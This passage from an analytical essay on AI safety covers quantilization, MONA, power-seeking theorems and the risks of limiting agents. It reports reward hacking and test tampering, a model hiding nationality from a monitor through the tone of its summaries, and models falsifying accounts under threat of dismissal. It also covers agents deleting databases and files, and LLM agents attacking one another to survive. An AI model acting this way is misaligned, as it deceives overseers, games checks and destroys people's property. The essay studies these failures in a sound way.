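An uninformed objective contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The primordial value is the best expected result of optimizing such an objective with full knowledge of the environment. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximizes the score that an untrained network gives to its camera images. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and people would probably not survive. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call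 a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. A capable agent rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. Recorded outages would fall until a catastrophic blackout. This supports the premise that a wrong objective leads to serious harm only if the agent is competent, although an incompetent agent can still cause accidents, as the deleted inbox showed.

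### How much a safe objective must specify

The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's expected result is to reach the safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $\overline V$ is the primordial value and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under an uninformed objective. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the highest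 of these probabilities.

The bound rises as $p$ falls because the agent needs more alternatives when fewer outcomes are attainable. A proxy that identifies only one good outcome is of little use, since that outcome is probably unattainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy has to rank about a million good outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

The bound depends heavily on the values of its terms. Suppose $V^{\dagger}$ is 0.5 and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is one in a million. The $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term is then only about 9 bits. If $p$ is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 9 million bits, or about a megabyte. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least about a gigabyte, which is much less than the text used to train a language model.

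Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is close to the number needed to describe one in full only if very few of the possible outcomes are safe. That may be true, but the theorem does not prove it.

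The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. In this theorem, $p$ is the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ could be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for small groups, but less so for a group such as "all futures in which the lights stay on". If the agent could reach one of the groups half the time, the bound in the example would fall to 18 bits.

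Finally, the designer in the formal model must set the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it can keep asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. They also leave open whether an AI system that stops learning after training, as most deployed systems do, would optimize an objective as the theorem requires.

### Goldilocks' Law

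If a safe objective requires too much information, the designer can limit the agent instead. In the model, the agent starts with an equal chance of choosing any of the best uninformed plans, then shifts toward plans with higher proxy scores:

$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi) \;\propto\; P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

$P_0(\pi)$ is the starting probability of plan $\pi$, $\hat f(\pi)$ is its expected proxy score, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it almost always takes the starting plan with the highest expected proxy score.

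Suppose that 49.95 per cent of the starting plans are useless, with a proxy score and a true value of 0. Another 49.95 per cent are good, with a proxy score and a true value of 1. The remaining 0.1 per cent are disasters, with a proxy score of 3 but a true value of −1.

| Optimization pressure | Chance of a good plan | Chance of a disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
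| 1 | 72.3% | 1.1% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 80.3% | 8.8% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 53.8% | 43.5% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 14.3% | 85.4% | −0.71 |

Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some pressure above zero let the agent beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that some starting plans are sometimes better than others.

The theorem gives a designer little practical guidance. The proof builds its proxy by adding random noise to the true reward, then shows that the first slight increase in pressure helps. The gain could be tiny, and her own proxy may contain worse errors than random noise. The theorem also does not specify how much pressure is right. In the table, the average value is almost the same at pressures of 1 and 2, but disasters are eight times as likely at 2. The average proxy score rises at every step, so she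 could not use it to decide when to stop.

Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a trained model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, mentions the intuition that an agent needs more optimization to discover a reward hack than to discover the desired behaviour. If so, a moderate limit would prevent more harmful behaviour than desired behaviour. But according to the paper, a general limit would probably weaken all of the agent's planning and execution, and the added safety would not justify that loss. A better limit would mainly restrict the harmful behaviour.

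### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top 10 per cent.

Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any kind of harm that is never negative, it follows that

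$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

If ordinary actions have an expected harm of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has an expected harm of at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful action highest, in which case a maximizer would always choose it. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

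A satisficer has no such guarantee, because extreme plans are often good enough. It might even build a maximizer to do the job, since a maximizer would easily meet the required standard. *New paper* (2015), in which MIRI announced work by its employee Taylor, replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution. That protection could weaken over time if people start routinely handing their work to powerful AI agents, because doing so would then be an ordinary action.

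The guarantee is therefore only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy one would come from. Human demonstrations are one possible source. Carey (2019) tested this on three games with flawed proxies in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized this reward fell over.

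The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximizers in all three games. They did substantially better than imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping game, and only when they used the top 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game, the only one to which the theory's guarantee applied. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action; without that limit, imitation is safer.

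Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which people take 1 per cent of the time. People would take all three once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.1$ could take each one 10 per cent of the time, and all three once in a thousand. That is a thousandfold increase in risk, whereas quantilizing the whole sequence at once would allow at most a tenfold increase. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by applying the limit to the agent's whole policy, and gives an algorithm whose running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

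### Power-seeking without maximizing

Agents that optimize less may still seek power, meaning the ability to reach many different outcomes. In earlier work, Turner and others proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many other decision rules have the same tendency.

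In its main example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left and can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, in some order. There are six possible orders, and the table shows how many of them make survival more likely than death under each decision rule.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
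| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer: picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizer: picks at random from the best two | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random from all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Agents choose survival more often than death under every rule because two of the three outcomes require survival. The proof assumes the rule is retargetable, which means that whenever an agent chooses death, swapping the values of some outcomes would make it choose survival. The tendency grows with the number of options. If going right leads to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

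This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent becomes safe just by optimizing less hard. But the last row also shows that the result implies little about any particular agent. An agent that picks at random has no interest in survival and survives only because most of its options require survival. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that the theorems describe tendencies across many possible goals, not the behavior of an agent with a given goal. Clark also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent toward certain choices. Gallow finds a bias toward keeping options open but none toward self-preservation.

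The theorem also applies to quantilizers only if their base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. If the base distribution consists of human actions, and people rarely try to seize power in that situation, Taylor's bound still limits how often the quantilizer will try to.

A different limit, the inability to carry out complex plans, does prevent power-seeking. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN cannot leave the first room, whatever reward a programmer gives it. Algorithms that explore better can leave, so changing the reward can make them seek outcomes elsewhere in the game. Turner and Tadepalli attributed the safety of agents in 2022 to the same inability. However, the skill that would let an agent resist its designers also makes it useful. This counts against the premise that limits reduce harmful competence more than useful competence,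 at least for limits on general ability.

### Training an agent to be short-sighted

Turner and Tadepalli worry less about agents that can be retargeted only over their immediate actions, not over final outcomes, but they also expect such agents to be less useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep more of that usefulness with MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), a training method from Google DeepMind.

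Instead of raising the total reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, MONA adjusts each action to increase only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

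Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct, but the program earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

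Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had first instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.

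In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries instead. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but warned of "very little disposable income" for an English applicant with identical figures. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

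The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected this. Agents trained with a longer horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward, but agents trained with MONA did not. Adding errors to the overseer's predictions made the agent less reliable, but even with large errors, at least one training horizon gave good results without the hack.

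Approval has to come from the overseer's own judgment of the plan, and the method stops working if approval depends on actual outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries.

MONA also cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. The overseer must be able to evaluate each step, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent. MONA gives an agent no reason to learn a multi-step hack, but the agent may have learned one elsewhere.

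The limit also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because they thought reward hacks were still easy enough to detect and fix. The limit looks more worthwhile where measured success is a poor guide to true success. In the programming experiment, for example, it made the agent more useful as well as safer.

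### Many limited agents

Developers could also divide a job among several agents, none of which can do much harm alone. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that developers restrict what each agent can observe, do and spend. For example, an office assistant should not combine access to private data with exposure to untrusted web pages and the ability to send messages outside the company, because a malicious page could contain instructions that make it send the data to a stranger.

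Building a system from separate agents, and recording what passes between them, makes it easier to trace a failure and repair one part without disturbing the rest. Designers could also borrow from centuries of experience with firms, markets and voting. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system will have less general ability for the same computation, and they do not recommend it for every task. A single agent may do better when a job requires one long chain of reasoning.

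The main objection follows from the proposal's own argument that it would be useful. Hyland and colleagues argue that a group, such as a firm or a body made of cells, can do things that none of its members can. But this applies to harmful tasks too. One agent might collect employees' names, a second write persuasive messages and a third send them. Each would stay within its permissions, but together they would be running a fraud. Limiting each agent therefore does not limit the group unless something also checks what the agents do together.

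That check may require a coordinator with broad abilities, because the coordinator assigns all the work and sees all the results. Hyland and colleagues warn that an unrestricted coordinator would bring back the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid. They suggest using several coordinators that have narrow tasks and check one another, and requiring human approval for critical decisions. The agents might still collude, or one agent might pose as several to win a vote.

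### Whether the limits would last

A limit protects people only while it stays in place, and some limits are easy to remove. A developer can quickly raise a token budget, widen an agent's permissions or change $q$ from 0.1 to 0.001, and will be tempted to if a competitor's unrestricted agent does better work. MONA's limit is somewhat harder to remove because it shapes what the agent learns, so a developer would have to retrain the agent to undo it. An agent can also get around its limits by handing work to an agent without them.

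Removing a limit later can be worse than never having imposed it. The simulated bird, for example, would have kept making its rounds even after it could see every worm. A developer who relaxes a limit therefore cannot assume that the agent will keep behaving well, because its good record covers only its behavior under the limit.

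## The argument that limits make agents more dangerous

An agent's limits can keep it from foreseeing the results of actions it can still take. The agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox had lost the instruction to wait for her approval, but it could still delete emails faster than she could stop it. There are four arguments that limits make agents more dangerous, and each could be right even if the others are wrong.

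### Accidents without a bad aim

An agent with a harmless goal can do serious damage if it can take irreversible actions and sometimes fails to foresee their effects. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a model that only writes text. A developer can filter out a harmful sentence, but not an email that an agent has already sent.

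A coding agent accidentally deleted about 48,000 files while rebuilding a testing environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on a Windows computer, for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted those.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents cause damage while completing a task. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the text of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change. Four strong agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95 per cent of 150 such tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the damage the researchers were looking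 for.

Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of the 25 tasks they checked. Still, the stronger agents repeated many of the weaker ones' mistakes, so the damage was not just due to chance.

The best reply to the accident argument is that people usually notice such failures and contain them. An agent that has wiped a database by mistake has no reason to hide it, and the owner can restore a backup. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case that partly supports this reply. Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, destroyed it and admitted the mistake, but the backups saved only some of the data.

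Containment fails when the agent acts faster than its supervisor. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Deleting the 48,000 files took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Containment also fails when nobody can undo the action. The same agent damaged the project's record of earlier versions beyond recovery, and other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup. An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

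Running many copies of an agent makes rare accidents common. Suppose an agent destroys something valuable in one task out of 100,000. A single copy that does 20 tasks a day would do this about once every 14 years, but 10,000 copies would do it about twice a day. Copies of one model also share its systematic deviations, so a change to widely used software could trigger the same mistake in thousands of places before anyone reacts.

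Finally, nobody can contain damage they haven't noticed. A user who checks only whether the two files merged correctly would approve the script that emptied one of them.

Some accidents look like failures of foresight even though the agent foresaw the harm, so better foresight would not prevent them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes an agent that was falsely accused of doing its work badly. It recognized that removing a setting would disable a website's secure connection, then removed the setting anyway and caused an outage. *SEAM* (2026) tests everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can recognize only by combining two harmless facts. According to its subtitle, agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway".

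More computation may not provide better foresight either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved performance. Restricting what an agent may delete is a more dependable remedy. The accident argument is therefore mainly an objection to limiting what an agent understands without also limiting what it can do.

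### Agents that are running out

Scarcity can change what an agent does even if it plans perfectly. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that acts for a principal, the person or firm that gave it the job. The agent has a budget, which could stand for money, energy or a customer's patience. After each action, the budget changes according to

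$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the budget after step $t$ and $R_t$ is the reward or loss at that step. The agent can never lose more than it has left, and once the budget reaches zero it has to stop.

In the paper's main example, an assistant can ask the user for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one. The budget is the user's remaining goodwill. The table shows the average value of each choice when the assistant has 10 points of goodwill and one turn left.

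| Choice | Possible results | Average for the principal | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

In a disaster, the principal loses 100 points but the agent loses only the 10 it has left, so the agent gives the extreme answer. On the last turn, it would do so with any budget below 50. Similarly, an agent that manages investments stops losing when the firm goes bankrupt, while the owners may still have to deal with the debts.

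With many turns to go, an agent with a small budget becomes too cautious instead. It would lose all its future rewards if it ran out, so it keeps asking for more detail until it has built up enough goodwill to take risks. In this example, the agent stops choosing the extreme answer somewhere between 100 and 200 turns. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer the principal wants.

Punishing disasters more severely doesn't help. If the principal changed the loss from 100 to 1,000, the agent with 10 points would still expect to lose only 10. Rewarding satisfied users more doesn't help either, because the extreme answer satisfies them slightly more often.

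Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a principal can always prevent a bad outcome by raising other rewards if the agent has an action that shares no possible results with the risky one. In the example, asking for more detail is such an action. The principal would have to raise the reward for asking from 1 to more than 9, and the agent would then ask a question when a moderate answer would have been more useful.

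Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by running out. The smaller the safer action's survival advantage, the further ahead the agent must plan. An agent with little computation may be unable to plan that far, and horizon truncation then makes it reckless. The researchers derived these remedies mathematically and did not test them on deployed agents. Their results also imply that topping up the budget would work, if the principal has the resources.

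A small test of language models by Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggests that limited thinking can have the opposite effect. A player starts with $1 and has three rounds. In each round, the player chooses a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends early if the money runs out. Because the player can't lose more than they have, they should start with gold, which leads to an average of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. Three reasoning models started with gold when allowed to think as long as they needed, but with silver when told to think as little as possible. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not as a statistical result.

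Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, created a harsher form of scarcity by placing two simulated agents side by side, nearly out of energy and with no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83 per cent of trials, but in 17 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Two Gemini models attacked in half the trials, and the other five models never did. Judging by the percentages, each model probably had only about six trials.

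In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) told four models managing a company's accounts that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. In two profitable years, every report was accurate. By the third year of losses, three of the models falsified profits in four of their five runs, and the fourth did so in two. Some also overwrote the original records. But the models had no losses to hide in the profitable years, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat from a general reluctance to report bad news.

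The main objection to the scarcity argument is that some agents behave badly even without scarcity. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) found that some models exploited others even when resources were abundant, with up to 36 violations in a single simulation. Ample budgets would remove the incentive that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe, but they would not make such models trustworthy.

### Small errors in changing oneself

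Some agents can change their own program, or influence the people who will change it. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that this ability is harmless to a perfectly rational agent if it foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. For example, a chess program whose goal is to win has no reason to change that goal to losing.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that the result fails for an agent that does not always choose the best action. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and its initial choice falls short of the best possible total by at most $\epsilon$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the expected future value it has lost by step $t$ through changing itself is at most

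$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially with time. The second is the most any agent could earn from that point on, so the loss stops growing only when it reaches that maximum.

This happens because the agent discounts future rewards. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best possible total is 10. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself to work perfectly for 44 steps and do nothing useful from then on. At the start, all the rewards after step 44 are worth only $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$, so an agent that makes errors of size $\epsilon = 0.1$ might accept the change.

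If the agent could not rewrite itself, it would choose again at step 45. It would then lose 10 by giving up all future rewards, a hundred times its usual error, so it would continue working. Self-modification lets it make the choice early, when discounting makes the loss look tiny. Lighter discounting delays the collapse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would have to work for nearly 690 steps before the loss from stopping became small enough.

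Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal, an inaccurate model of the world or a discount factor that is too low. These agents can lose a lot, but self-modification does not make the loss grow over time. A perfect optimizer would reject the change in the example however heavily it discounted the future, because 0.097 is still greater than zero. If an agent has any of these limits and also chooses imperfectly, its losses can grow exponentially again.

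The theorem describes the worst case. It assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that its goal neither rewards nor penalizes such changes, and that nobody corrects it. It also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. Most real changes would presumably do less harm, and a developer could test each one and reject those that make the agent worse.

But a test can miss the decline if the test itself is limited. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of updates that all pass such a test. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks but takes too long on each, so it scores 0 on a timed test. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten. This can happen even if nobody designs the updates to cheat.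 Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

Experiments have found gradual decline in language-model agents too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. It proposes a short round of safety training afterwards. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring how far an agent has drifted and penalizing changes that break its constraints.

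Such corrections have to keep working as the agent changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent can expand its own capacity without limit, a finite amount of correction may no longer carry over to new situations. Neither the warning nor the experiments establish that real agents decline exponentially.

### Good conduct that depended on a limit

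Developers routinely give agents more computation, memory and tools. A substitute goal that worked well under the old limits may then stop working well, as with the simulated bird, and developers may be unable to predict this from the agent's earlier good behavior.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent has such a substitute goal. If the limited agent would behave well whether or not it has that goal, a thousand good results do not change the estimate, because they were equally likely in both cases. A thousand independent tasks without a failure would still make it unlikely that the limited agent fails more than 0.3 per cent of the time, but only on similar tasks under the same limits.

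The coin game is a small example of the problem. A developer who had tested the three reasoning models while allowing them little thinking would have seen them choose the safe coin, and might not have expected them to gamble when they could think for longer. Their goal need not have changed, since they may only have worked out, by thinking longer, that they could not lose more than $1.

Other evidence supports the opposite view. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 41 per cent of the tasks without the damage, compared with 27 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Developers change much more than an agent's limits between versions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lifting a limit. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that good conduct may survive further training, but also cites findings that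 training on harmless data can weaken it.

A cautious developer could lift the limits gradually and test the agent again at each stage. This would work only if the tests include situations in which the designer's objective and a likely substitute call for different actions. For example, the bird's substitute goal would show up only in a test where the bird could see the worms. The agent must also be unable to tell the tests from real work, or it may behave well only during tests.

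Each increase must be small enough that bad conduct appears before it can do irreparable harm. That is hard to guarantee, because a harmful strategy can appear suddenly, as it did in the traffic simulation. Testing each increase in isolation before the agent receives it in real use provides some protection. The test should allow more time and computation than the agent will have in real use, since people may later find ways to give it more.

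The effect of raising one limit can also depend on the others. More memory might be harmless until the agent gets a tool for moving money. With five levels each of computation, memory and access to tools, there are 125 combinations, so a developer who raises one limit at a time will leave most combinations untested. The developer also has to be able to restore the old limits, which is difficult once customers depend on the new abilities or other people have copies of the model.

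### Likelihood, severity and detection

Accidents are the most likely of these dangers because they already happen. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. We can't calculate a rate from this count because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely, and Cyera sells protection against such incidents. Scarcity is also common because most agents work within a budget, but the evidence that it makes them reckless comes from simulations. Developers will almost certainly keep lifting limits, but it is unknown how many agents have a substitute goal that would then cause harm. Exponential decline through self-modification is the least likely of the four because it requires an agent to have unusual freedom and go uncorrected.

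An accident usually destroys only what one agent can reach, unless many copies make the same mistake. Scarcity is most harmful when an agent with little left to lose controls something far more valuable, such as a firm's investments. Self-modification could in theory destroy an agent's entire future usefulness, but that would not necessarily make the agent dangerous. A substitute goal that appears after the limits are gone could do the most harm, because the agent would pursue it with all its new abilities.

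A missing database is easy to detect, but other damage can go unnoticed when the agent still produces a successful result. Researchers can also expose the effects of scarcity fairly easily by giving an agent a small budget and watching what it does as the budget runs out. Decline through self-modification is harder to detect because every version may pass the same test. Substitute goals are the hardest to detect in advance because an agent that has one may behave perfectly as long as it remains limited.
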